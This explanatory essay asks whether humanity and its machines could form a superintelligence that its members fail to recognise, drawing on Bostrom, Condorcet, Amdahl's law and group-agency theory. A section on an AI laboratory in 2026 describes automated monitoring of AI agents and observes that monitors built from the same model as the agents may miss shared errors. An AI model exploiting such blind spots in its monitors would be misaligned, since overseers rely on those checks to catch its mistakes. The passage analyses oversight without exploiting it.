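# Whether humans and machines together could form a superintelligence, and whether its members could recognise it

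## The question and the argument behind it

Under the global brain hypothesis, people and the technologies connecting them form, or will form, one planet-wide information-processing system. A bolder version adds that this system is, or could become, a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People would then be parts of something far more capable than themselves, and they might not know it.

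Human societies, their communication networks and their computers might together form an intelligence far above any person's, and its members might be badly placed to see it. They may be in a similar position to certain ants in the Alps and the Rocky Mountains, which build their nests with the brood chambers facing south or east, towards the sun. Over the years the nests lengthen in that direction, so reliably in some species that Swiss mountaineers lost in fog can use them as a compass. The zoologist William Morton Wheeler cited these nests in his 1910 lecture *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* as one sign that a colony behaves as a unit. An ant working on the mound presumably does not know which way the nest points, though a climber can see this at a glance.

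### The argument in five steps

The case for taking this possibility seriously runs as follows.

1. A group can have cognitive abilities that none of its members has.
2. Humanity, together with its networks and computers, is such a group, and it is a single system, more than a mere collection of people and machines.
3. The abilities of that system exceed human abilities by so much, and in so many fields, that it counts as a superintelligence.
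4. A member of a group need not be able to perceive the group's thinking.
5. So a superintelligence of which we are parts could exist without our recognising it, though an observer outside it might see it.

Step 1 has everyday examples among animals. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, describe one from a talk by Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute. A monkey needs to know which rivals it could beat in a fight, but it has an incomplete picture of past fights. When it judges another monkey to be stronger, it gives that monkey a visible signal of submission. Together, these signals combine what all the monkeys have learned, so they rank the group more accurately than one monkey could from its own limited experience. The ranking helps monkeys avoid fights they would lose, and it lets the few to whom nearly all the others defer break up quarrels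 safely. This collective ability is narrow, but step 1 requires only a narrow one.

Step 2 depends on what turns a collection into one thing. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought it was the permanence of the relations among the parts. Loose stones, bricks and wood, for example, become a house once someone connects them in fixed ways. Humanity easily passes this test, since trade routes, languages and cables persist while people come and go. But a house also passes, even though it can't solve problems, so calling humanity a single *thinking* system requires a stricter test.

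Step 3 is also harder to establish than it may look, because it requires showing that a system vastly outperforms its members at nearly everything, not just at something. *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) uses a weaker standard, defining a global brain as a self-organised system whose collective activity yields higher levels of information processing than individuals can attain. A good weather service, with its stations, models and forecasters, arguably does that already.

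Economic history offers a precedent for step 4. People in Lancashire took to making cotton, those in Staffordshire pottery and those in Sheffield cutlery, without any ruler telling them to. Spencer wrote in his 1860 essay *The Social Organism* that each citizen pursued his own welfare and none was conscious of any need for a division of labour, yet the division of labour became steadily more complete. Few people noticed until quite modern times, which shows that a large and vital pattern can go unseen by the people who make it up. Because they did eventually notice, the example supports "need not perceive" but not "cannot perceive". Edgar Allan Poe imagined a more lasting ignorance in a passage from *The Island of the Fay*, which Heylighen (2012) quotes in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. Poe pictured the Earth as one vast sentient being that is about as aware of us as we are of the microbes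 in our brains, and that we take for lifeless matter.

The conclusion in step 5 uses the word "could", so it requires only that steps 2 and 3 describe a possible situation, in which some civilisation, ours or a later one, is a single system with abilities far beyond those of its members. A stronger version of the argument concludes that such a superintelligence does exist and that we are living inside it. This version needs evidence that steps 2 and 3 are true of humanity now, which step 4 cannot supply. Step 4 only weakens the objection that we would surely have noticed. If members need not perceive the group's thinking, their failure to perceive it is little evidence against the superintelligence. It is not evidence for one either, because people would also notice nothing if no superintelligence existed.

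### Four terms

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems through the interaction of its members, measured at the level of the group. The monkeys' pooled ranking is an example. Millhouse and colleagues add that the parts must have some agency, intelligence or ability to react of their own, and that this must be central to the intelligence of the whole. Otherwise every computer would qualify, because it has many interacting transistors. Flack also pointed out that the same kind of pooling can produce collective stupidity.

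A superorganism is a group of organisms so tightly organised that biologists describe it as one organism. A termite colony, for example, can replace a lost breeding pair from a reserve of other males and females, much as a body repairs an injury.

A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it arises from the parts but is unexpected given the principles that govern them. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives the example of cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by a few simple rules. Shapes called gliders form and travel across such a grid although no rule mentions them. Anyone with the rules, the starting position and enough time could work out in advance that they would appear. A strongly emergent property would be one that nobody could deduce even in principle, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. In an earlier note included in the same paper,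 he calls emergence a psychological property, since it depends partly on how hard an observer finds the deduction. A superintelligence made of people and machines could therefore surprise its members without any new laws of nature, because the deduction might be too long for any of them to complete.

A level of description is the scale and vocabulary in which someone describes a system. One naturalist may report that ants are following trails, while another watching the same ants reports that a colony is choosing between two sources of food. Moving up a level means discarding detail. Flack's example is temperature, which reflects the average energy of the molecules in a solution but not the energy of each. Chalmers borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer operating system that begins to overload at around 35 users. This limit is a property of the whole running system, and a programmer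 could read much of the code without suspecting it. Step 4 relies on this kind of gap, since a member who knows its own part of the system well may still lack the description needed to recognise the group's thinking.

### Intelligence, agency and consciousness

When people call a society a mind, they may be claiming that it has intelligence, agency or phenomenal consciousness. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems. Agency is having goals and acting on them, and a group agent is a group that forms judgements and goals of its own and acts on them consistently. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences. In Chalmers's account, a system is conscious when there is something it is like to be that system.

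A group can be intelligent without its members recognising it, as a computer program called Copycat illustrates. Melanie Mitchell presented Copycat as a model of collective intelligence at the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues summarise. The program solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If 'abc' becomes 'aabbcc', what should 'def' become?" Many small software agents work on the puzzle in parallel. Some look for groups of letters and others for a rule that fits the example. When one agent finds something plausible, the others become more likely to find things that agree with it. A shared variable called temperature sets how randomly the agents behave, and their activity changes the temperature. Eventually they settle on an answer ("ddeeff") that no single agent chose.

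Copycat is intelligent, if only in a tiny domain, and its intelligence is collective. There is no good reason to think that it feels anything. It hardly has agency either, since its only goal is to solve the puzzle someone has typed in.

The five steps concern only intelligence. Even if all of them were true, the resulting superintelligence might have no purposes or experiences. Showing that a society acts with one will, or feels as one being, would require separate evidence. The people who developed the idea of a global brain did not always distinguish between claims about intelligence, will and experience.

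### The idea before the internet

The comparison of a society to a living body goes back at least to Aristotle, but Spencer worked it out in detail. In 1860 he argued that societies and organisms both start small, grow and become more complex, that their parts come to depend on one another, and that the whole outlives the parts. He compared telegraph wires running beside railways to nerves running beside arteries, and said that Parliament did for the country roughly what the cerebrum does for a vertebrate, averaging many interests into one course of action. He stopped short of attributing a mind to the nation, because in an animal one special tissue does the feeling, whereas in a society every member feels, and "the community as a whole has no corporate consciousness". He drew the political conclusion that the parts of an animal may rightly serve the whole, because the whole can be happy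 or miserable, but that the same does not hold for a society, which can be neither.

Fifty years later Wheeler said that the ant colony is literally an organism, by which he meant a coordinated system of activities directed to feeding, reproducing and protecting itself. As evidence, he noted that a colony keeps its identity and generally resists fusion with other colonies. The queen and the winged males and females correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and the sterile workers to the rest of its body. If an experimenter removes the workers from a young colony, a well-nourished queen will rear another brood, and if only the queen disappears, a worker will often start laying eggs. No individual directs any of this. Wheeler rejected the "spirit of the hive" that the poet Maurice Maeterlinck put in command of the bees. He objected even more strongly to the entelechy, an undetectable directing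 agency that the biologist Hans Driesch believed in, and thought it should be left to metaphysicians.

Neither Spencer nor Wheeler claimed that the whole was cleverer than its parts. Wheeler thought that an ant colony, if we could see the whole of it in action, would look like a gigantic rhizopod, a single-celled creature that feeds by pushing out threads of itself. He considered the colony's structure very simple compared with a single ant's. Spencer warned that anyone who insisted on comparing a society to a particular animal would have to choose a vertebrate much lower than a human. Both men were comparing organisation rather than ability, but their examples show that a group may be a single organism and still rank below its members, so accepting step 2 does not yet give anyone a reason to accept step 3.

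Another line of thought began with libraries. In 1935 the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could call up any part of it on a screen from an armchair. In the essays published as *World Brain* in 1938, H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia. A large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date, and everyone would have access to it. Wells hoped that the common understanding it produced would bring peace. People would knowingly build this world brain as a memory to consult, so the puzzle about recognising it does not arise. Heylighen judges that Wikipedia comes close to such a memory but is still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

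The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that evolution raises complexity and consciousness together, and that after the biosphere comes the noosphere, a global network of thought and communication. Humanity would become "a sort of super-consciousness". In his view, intelligence and experience rise together by a law of nature, but the case of Copycat gives reason to doubt this.

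The phrase "global brain" came from Peter Russell, a British writer who had studied computer science at Cambridge, where he watched one machine send commands to another in 1970. In *Preface from 3rd Edition of The Global Brain*, Russell recalls encountering James Lovelock's proposal that the biosphere regulates itself like a single organism, and wondering what humanity contributed to it. He thought our strength as a species was communication, so he came to see us as the planet's nervous system. His book appeared in 1982 as *The Awakening Earth* in Britain and as *The Global Brain* in America, where the publisher had test-marketed that title and thought it would sell better. By 2007 Russell was writing that the global brain he had predicted had become a reality. His evidence, which includes email, search engines and video chat, shows that people are connected but not what the connected whole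 can do.

Russell also argued, as Mayer-Kress and Barczys report, that evolution has several times moved to a new level of organisation when a system reached about ten billion units, and that the human population was approaching that number. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and points out that the usual estimate of the number of neurons in the brain had since risen from ten billion to a hundred billion.

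Heylighen sorts the tradition into three strands. Organicism, Spencer's strand, treats society as a living system, and Heylighen thinks it overlooks conflict. Encyclopedism, the strand of Otlet and Wells, is the project of building a universal store of knowledge, and it relies too much on planning. Emergentism, which includes Teilhard and Russell, is the view that a higher level of consciousness will arise. Heylighen suspects it of wishful thinking because its proponents assume that more communication will produce a global brain without explaining how. His own proposal draws on evolutionary theory and cybernetics, the study of communication and control in complex systems.

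Evolutionary biology, as he reports it, offers the tradition little support. Independent units have sometimes become parts of a larger individual, as single cells did when they formed the first animals. Such transitions are rare because the larger unit needs some way to stop free riders, members that take the benefits of cooperation and contribute nothing. Humans waver between solidarity and selfishness, and he concludes from this work that humanity is not yet a superorganism. This is strong evidence against step 2 if being one system requires the cohesion of an ant colony, but it may not require that. Free riding is a conflict of interests, and rivals can process information together without sharing any interests, as bidders at an auction do when they arrive at a price.

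## What would make a group a superintelligence

Bidders at an auction may settle on a better price than any of them could have named alone, but this does not make them better at composing a symphony or calming a frightened child. A list of things that groups do well therefore cannot establish step 3 of the argument, which also requires a standard of comparison. Whether a group counts as a superintelligence depends largely on that standard.

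### Bostrom's definitions

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people in almost all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A single computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue could qualify, whether or not it had experiences. The definition excludes existing human groups such as companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, one cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

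Whether a group is an intellect at all depends on its unity, which step 2 covers, but the point about performance does not depend on that. Appointing a spokesperson would not make the scientific community itself able to chat fluently, because the questioner would be talking to one scientist with one scientist's intelligence. The community takes months or years of experiments, reviews and disputes to reach a view on a new question.

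*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, gives a similar example. When someone steals chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops, an employee can react as fast as any person protecting their own gum, but the employee does all the quick thinking. The company worked out, perhaps over months or years, the procedures and incentives that put an alert employee near the door. An organisation can therefore respond quickly when one member can handle the matter, and cleverly when it has time, but it struggles to do both at once.

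In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still required a superintelligence to be superior in virtually all domains, and he described three forms it might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Adding intellects or organising them better could improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at ordinary ones. The gap between humans and other animals gives a rough idea of this difference in quality, since chimpanzees would presumably still be unable to do algebra if there were more of them or if they thought faster.

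Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence is directly good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually lead to the others. A sufficiently capable collective might design a very fast machine. Humanity may be doing something like this now, but building a superintelligence would not by itself make humanity one.

### Better than whom?

The 1998 definition compares the candidate with the best human brains, while the definition of collective superintelligence compares it with any current cognitive system. The second standard is far higher, so a group can meet the first and fail the second.

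In a single week, a modern state may forecast the weather, sequence the genes of a virus, collect taxes from millions of people and argue a treaty dispute in court. No individual could do all of that in a lifetime. A state may well count as a superintelligence when compared with one ordinary person, provided that it can answer each question through its best department and take as long as it likes. Its lead over the best human brains is smaller, because in some fields a state can do no better than its most brilliant employee.

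Today's civilisation cannot qualify as a superintelligence, whatever it achieves, if a superintelligence must vastly outperform "any current cognitive system". Either it is the most capable cognitive system we know of, and would have to outperform itself, or it is not a cognitive system and so not a candidate. This result follows from the word "current" and is not evidence of how clever humanity is. Humanity in 2026 would probably pass if compared with the hunter-gatherer bands of 20,000 years ago, and a civilisation of the next century might pass if compared with ours.

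Whether we could have overlooked a superintelligence depends on what it has to outdo. If it need only outdo one person, many groups already qualify, but we haven't overlooked them, since everyone knows that a state can do more than a citizen. If it must vastly outdo everything that exists now, discovering one would be surprising, but our present civilisation is not one. Anyone who believes that we already live inside an unrecognised superintelligence needs a standard between these. One possibility is to compare humanity as a whole with its largest familiar parts, such as states, companies, markets and sciences, and ask whether the whole can do things far beyond any of them. The whole can do at least as much as its parts, but it is harder to show that it can do vastly more. The usual examples don't show this, because they are examples of what a particular company or science has done.

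"Human performance" is hard to define as a baseline because people rely on what others have made. A person with a library card and a telephone can answer many more questions than the same person on a desert island, and even there the person thinks with words and numbers that other people invented. If we credit all this help to the individual, the group's lead shrinks, but if we try to subtract it, we are left with someone who never learned to speak, and no one would choose that person to represent human intelligence.

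### How groups outdo their members

Groups can outperform their members in several ways, some of which contribute more to step 3 than others. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several, and the simplest is adding people. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but the therapy is no better, so nobody would call the group exceptionally intelligent for it.

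Division of labour does more, because it adds breadth. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any of its doctors understands. Even making a pencil takes many different skills, which one person would need a long time to learn. Since step 3 concerns performance across many fields, specialisation is groups' greatest advantage. A group that needs expertise in a new field can hire someone who has it instead of waiting for a member to learn it.

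Groups also store what their members learn. Being taught a method usually takes much less work than discovering it, so a student can pick up in a year what took mathematicians generations. Writing lets people teach others they never meet, and it lets a group keep knowledge after everyone who produced it has died. People in a group also catch one another's mistakes, which keeps the group from following a bad suggestion for too long. Groups mostly outperform individuals in small-group experiments, according to AI Impacts, but these experiments provide little evidence about a planet-sized group.

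These advantages may fade as a group grows. In a discussion attached to *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed to have counted significant advances in science and technology using four different lists. Advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, he said, while the number of journals rose by about as much. He blamed poor organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb, or even notice, most of what it produces. Another reader replied with an example from his own work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking several materials in exact positions and keeping every surface clean. On this account, later scientists make fewer advances each because their problems are harder, not because they are worse organised.

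The first reader did not give his data in the discussion, so his figures deserve little weight, and a falling rate of discovery would fit either explanation. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for step 3, though. If poor organisation is to blame, humanity could become far more capable just by organising its existing scientists better, but this would help much less if the easy discoveries have already been made.

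### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

Pooled judgement is the only advantage whose gain we can calculate. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose voters face a question with two possible answers, each voter is right with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

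With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its probability of being right is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, slightly better than a single voter's 0.6. With 101 voters it rises to about 0.98, and it approaches certainty as the number grows, even though each voter is still right with probability 0.6.

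The same arithmetic makes a group less reliable than its members when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and a majority of 101 with probability about 0.02. This is one way to produce the collective stupidity that Flack warned about.

Independence is the assumption that real groups are most likely to violate. If the 101 voters all repeat the same newspaper on half of all questions, the newspaper is right 60% of the time, and they judge independently on the other half, each voter is still right with probability 0.6. But the majority is now right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79. Adding a million more voters would raise this only to 0.80, because extra voters don't help on questions where everyone repeats the newspaper. If everyone copied the newspaper every time, the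 majority would be right only as often as a single voter.

Machine learning programmers often combine several models by letting them vote, with more weight for the more confident ones. According to a reader's comment on the AI Impacts page, such combinations won the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting how people would rate films, and most of the contests on the data-science site Kaggle. They work when the models reached their results somewhat independently, which copies of a single language model did not, because they share the same training. Giving the copies different instructions, or some randomness in how they choose words, will vary their answers and help remove accidental slips, but it won't remove a mistake they all learned in training. A thousand copies that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Models from different companies should be less alike, but they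 too learn from overlapping collections of text, so treating them as independent voters in Condorcet's formula will overestimate the probability that the majority is right.

The same problem affects the global brain. Networks let people share what they know, which helps them divide labour and store knowledge. But if networks lead people to consult the same few sources or language models, they also make people's errors more alike. A more connected humanity might therefore know more but be worse at correcting its errors by majority vote.

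Condorcet's voters also need someone to give them two answers to choose from. Neither the theorem nor a larger crowd supplies new ideas, but Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes scientific creativity, which requires new ideas.

### Tasks that nobody can divide

Groups do best on tasks they can split into pieces about the right size for one person and work on in parallel. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Other tasks are hard to split. No number of people could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move. Ten people looking up a fact on the internet would find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person who thought and typed ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the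 time.

Computer scientists express the limit as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to be done in sequence, and *n* workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). If a tenth of the job cannot be shared, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast. The formula overestimates the speedup for groups of people because it leaves out the time they spend explaining things to one another.

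Speed is perhaps a less serious limitation than depth, since a group that takes a year to reach a superb answer has still reached it. According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This is a thought experiment that nobody can check, and Einstein had help. He needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to guide him through the geometry, and he built on centuries of other people's physics. Still, it is hard to see how to divide the central insight among ten thousand people, because nobody knew what the parts were before someone had the idea.

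A reader of the article replied that organisation might supply the missing depth. The reader suggested that many ordinary minds could imitate a greater one if they interacted in the right way, and that companies may already have evolved some of the necessary structure. The reader is right about depth, at least in principle. People with pencils can carry out the steps of any computer program, given enough paper and time, so if some program could produce deep ideas, a well-drilled crowd could too. The reader thought the same might be true of speed, but this is much less plausible, because people take seconds to pass on a message and a group can't finish a task faster than the steps it involves. Existing companies also evolved under pressure to make money, not to imitate a greater mind, and ordinary minds in a sensible arrangement are usually enough to make money.

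### Are states and corporations superintelligent already?

A defender of step 3 could still make a good case. A large state or company employs people in many fields, including some of the best. It can give each problem to whoever is best at it, so it should do at least as well as its best member in every field. Its records, specialists and committees then raise its performance further. Being spread over many buildings does not disqualify it, because Bostrom's early definition allowed for a network of computers. Its conversations are slow, but a superintelligence might be slow at a few things, since even the strict definitions require superiority only in "practically every" field or "virtually all" domains.

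This case is weakest where the organisation hands over a problem, because it must recognise which member is best or which of several answers is right. A quiz team does this fairly well by choosing the answer it finds most credible. A government choosing between two economists does less well, because the people who choose often cannot judge the answers. Even when an organisation picks its best member, it gets only that member's quality of thought, just as employing Einstein in 1905 does not earn the Swiss patent office credit for relativity.

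AISafety.info concludes that corporations can be considered superintelligent "only in a limited sense". They lack superhuman speed and quality. They come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserved that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present-day groups.

A comment on the AI Impacts page proposes a stricter test. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks bad to a grandmaster, the grandmaster should conclude that the move is good and that he has missed something. The commenter calls the program "instrumentally efficient" relative to the grandmaster, meaning that he can't find a better way for it to reach its goal. Corporations fail this test, so the commenter infers that they are not superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because many outsiders had seen for years that keeping him was a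 mistake. The mistake persisted because they could not make money by correcting it.

That inference is too quick, because chess programs far stronger than any human still make some real mistakes, as the same commenter concedes. A system can therefore be far more capable than us and still do things we can rightly criticise. Another reader added that efficiency is relative, and that a corporation might look inefficient compared with a market but not compared with a person. The examples still provide some evidence against corporations being superintelligent, because general wisdom is one of the fields on Bostrom's 1998 list, and an organisation that keeps making errors its customers can see is not much wiser than they are.

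Organisations exceed any person in breadth and capacity, but they don't greatly exceed people in speed, deep original thought or good sense. The claim that they greatly exceed people in virtually all domains is therefore wrong. It looks true mainly when we judge organisations by their best work and give them unlimited time.

### Constituting a superintelligence or containing one

Advances in AI could make step 3 look true for the wrong reason. If a chess club buys a program that can beat all its members, the members own a great chess player but have not become parts of one. The club contains the ability, whereas the monkeys in Flack's example together make up their group's ability, because the ranking exists only through their signals to one another.

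A simple test is to imagine taking the people away. If the club's members go home and leave the computer running, it plays as well as before, but without the monkeys there is no ranking. The test should count only people who help solve the problem. The chess program would stop if nobody paid the electricity bill, and a mathematician would stop if nobody brought any food, but neither the person who pays the bill nor the cook is part of the calculation. We can also imagine taking the machines away. If the remaining people do just as well, the machines added nothing. A superintelligence of people and computers together, of the kind that step 3 describes, should lose much of its ability in either case.

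The distinction matters for the conclusion that "a superintelligence of which we are parts" could escape our notice. A superintelligent machine in a data centre would belong to our civilisation, but however dangerous or wonderful it was, it would not make us parts of a larger mind. It also need not be hard to find, since it would probably have a name, an owner and paying users.

### An AI laboratory in 2026

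Most real organisations are harder to classify than a chess club, and AI laboratories are among the hardest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published figures on its own research in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Claude "led" 26% of the AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Claude did none of the work that Anthropic measured entirely without people.

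In October, Anthropic published a study of its workforce, based on internal data and 17 interviews with employees. By August, the agents working directly with employees ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked, according to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). These hours measure time spent running programs and using tools, not useful work, so they don't show that Anthropic gained the equivalent of 30,000 extra researchers. In some teams, reading all of Claude's output from these sessions could have taken up more than half the working week. Employees said that checking results and coordinating the work were becoming serious limits. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention," as quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic.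 Its Report Explains Why*.

That engineer was describing Amdahl's law from experience. Agents can write code in parallel, but if a person must approve the result, the approvals form a queue. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has instead automated much of the monitoring of its agents. One monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most pressing reach a person. The monitors and the agents may well be versions of the same model, in which case the monitors are more likely to miss the kinds of mistakes the agents tend to make.

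In the autumn of 2026, METR, an independent organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated what people and AI were achieving together at Anthropic. Its conclusions, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, were that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was likely due to AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was 1.3 times or 3 times. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from AI working alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these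 findings.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The laboratory as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast. If AI sped up some of the work twelvefold and left the rest alone, Amdahl's law would give a doubling overall when the untouched part was about 45% of the original work. This calculation is only an illustration of how a very large gain for individual members can become a modest one for the group. The self-ratings came from informal polls and interviews, and they concern a newer model than the ones in use for most of the year.

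Doubling the pace of work in one field is remarkable but far from superintelligence. The laboratory easily outdoes any single programmer at producing software, but it has not shown that it vastly outdoes people at diplomacy, medicine or raising children. It can also hardly count as vastly more capable than every current cognitive system when it relies on so many others for its chips, electricity and science.

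The laboratory is a more interesting case of the difference between constituting a superintelligence and containing one. If the people left, the agents would lose the researchers who set their goals and judge their results, and they could not do any measured part of the work fully autonomously. If the agents left, the people could still do research as they did before, but much more slowly. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Whatever research ability the laboratory has therefore belongs to people and machines together, and for now the laboratory passes the test in both directions.

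It may not pass for long. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, but Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its successor but might soon, according to Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*. If that happens, more and more of the laboratory's research would continue after the people had gone home. The laboratory might then come closer to housing a superintelligence in which its employees played a shrinking part.

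## When people and machines count as one system

An AI laboratory has a payroll, a chief executive and a shared store of code, so it is fairly easy to say who and what belongs to it. Step 2 of the argument treats billions of people and their machines as a single system, although they have nothing comparable. They are connected in many ways, but connections alone don't seem to be enough. Passengers on a train share a timetable and a wireless network, yet people don't usually ask what the passengers jointly believe. People do ask what a court believes, and the answer can differ from what most of its judges think.

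### Three judges and a contract

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that group agents are real in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Much of the debate about their view concerns a voting puzzle that Pettit called the discursive dilemma. In an example List gives, three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. They consider whether he did a certain thing (P) and whether the contract forbade it (Q). All three accept that he is liable if and only if P and Q are both true.

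| | Did he do it? (P) | Did the contract forbid it? (Q) | Is he liable? (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it will contradict itself. It will find that the contract forbade the act, that the defendant did it, and that he is not liable.

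If the court voted only on P and Q and derived the verdict from the results, it would find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he is not. If it voted only on the verdict, it would clear him, but its written reasons would have to deny P or Q, each of which a majority accepts. To be consistent, the court must either leave a question unanswered or give at least one answer that most of its members reject.

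A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose a defendant is liable only if three conditions are all met, and each of three judges thinks a different one has failed. Each condition then passes by two votes to one. If the court bases its verdict on these votes, it will find the defendant liable, although every judge believes he isn't.

List reports Pettit's argument that any group that forms collective judgements, not just a court, may face this problem. A sailing club might vote in spring to build a jetty and in summer not to borrow money. In autumn, a majority might oppose raising the subscription, which is the only other way to pay for the jetty. The majorities need not include the same people, so this can happen without anyone being muddled or dishonest. But if the club always follows the latest majority, it will have a plan it cannot carry out. To act sensibly,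 it has to treat its earlier decisions as binding and reason from them, sometimes against what most members now want. Its past decisions, as well as its members' current views, therefore help predict what it will do.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives a general argument for treating group agents as real. If we cannot explain how something behaves without assuming it has a certain property, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think it does, just as we do with gravity. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as an agent pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A firm with accounts, targets and a budget seems to meet all three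 conditions.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which reports an empirical test of the dilemma, rejects this use of it. According to the paper, the dilemma hints that we expect one standard of rationality from individuals and another from the majority-voting systems they use to cooperate, so it bears on how to design institutions, not on whether group minds exist. This seems right about the dilemma taken alone. Repairing a bad way of counting votes does not create a mind, since a pocket calculator could derive the verdict from P and Q. But List's argument also relies on explanation, and the sailing club's minutes explain things that its members' opinions do not.

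Lars Moen raises a more practical difficulty, that members can vote strategically. Suppose the court has agreed to vote on P and Q and derive the verdict. Judge 2 believes P but wants the defendant to go free. If he votes against P, it fails two to one and the defendant goes free. The court has then officially found that the defendant did not do the thing, though two of the three judges believe he did. Moen argues that such voting can make the group's method of correcting itself irrelevant, because the members' preferences settle the outcome. A group agent therefore needs fairly sincere members, or rules that give them little to gain by lying.

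We may also be able to describe what cooperating people do more simply. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs must match their intentions closely, but we can explain how they do it without a third agent called "the pair". Unlike the sailing club, the sofa carriers have no accumulated decisions to keep consistent.

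### Humanity keeps no minutes

List allows that a group can be an agent even if its members disagree deeply about its direction and struggle for control of it. He excludes groups that lack organisation, such as pedestrians who happen to be on the same street. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who jointly provide something they all need, if they do no more than cooperate. They may share intentions and have a large effect together, but the agents are still the individuals.

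Humanity as a whole looks more like the pedestrians than like the court. It has no procedure for settling P one year and Q the next, and no record that commits it to accepting what follows from them. The United Nations' records mostly concern what states have agreed or failed to agree. List's explanatory argument supports the same conclusion. In the theories he cites, the two superpowers were the players in the Cold War, and adding humanity as a third player would not have explained their moves any better.

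The eradication of smallpox is perhaps the closest humanity has come to acting as a group agent. The World Health Organization coordinated a campaign to find and stop outbreaks, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it despite the Cold War. For this one purpose, much of humanity had something like a belief about where the disease was, a goal and a way of acting. But it had them through an organisation with a staff and a budget. The campaign suggests that humanity could become a group agent for a particular task if somebody organised it, but not that it already is one.

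This does not refute step 2, which requires a single thinking system but does not require that system to have a unified will. The world might still reach answers the way Copycat does, with hardly any agency.

### Heylighen's global superorganism

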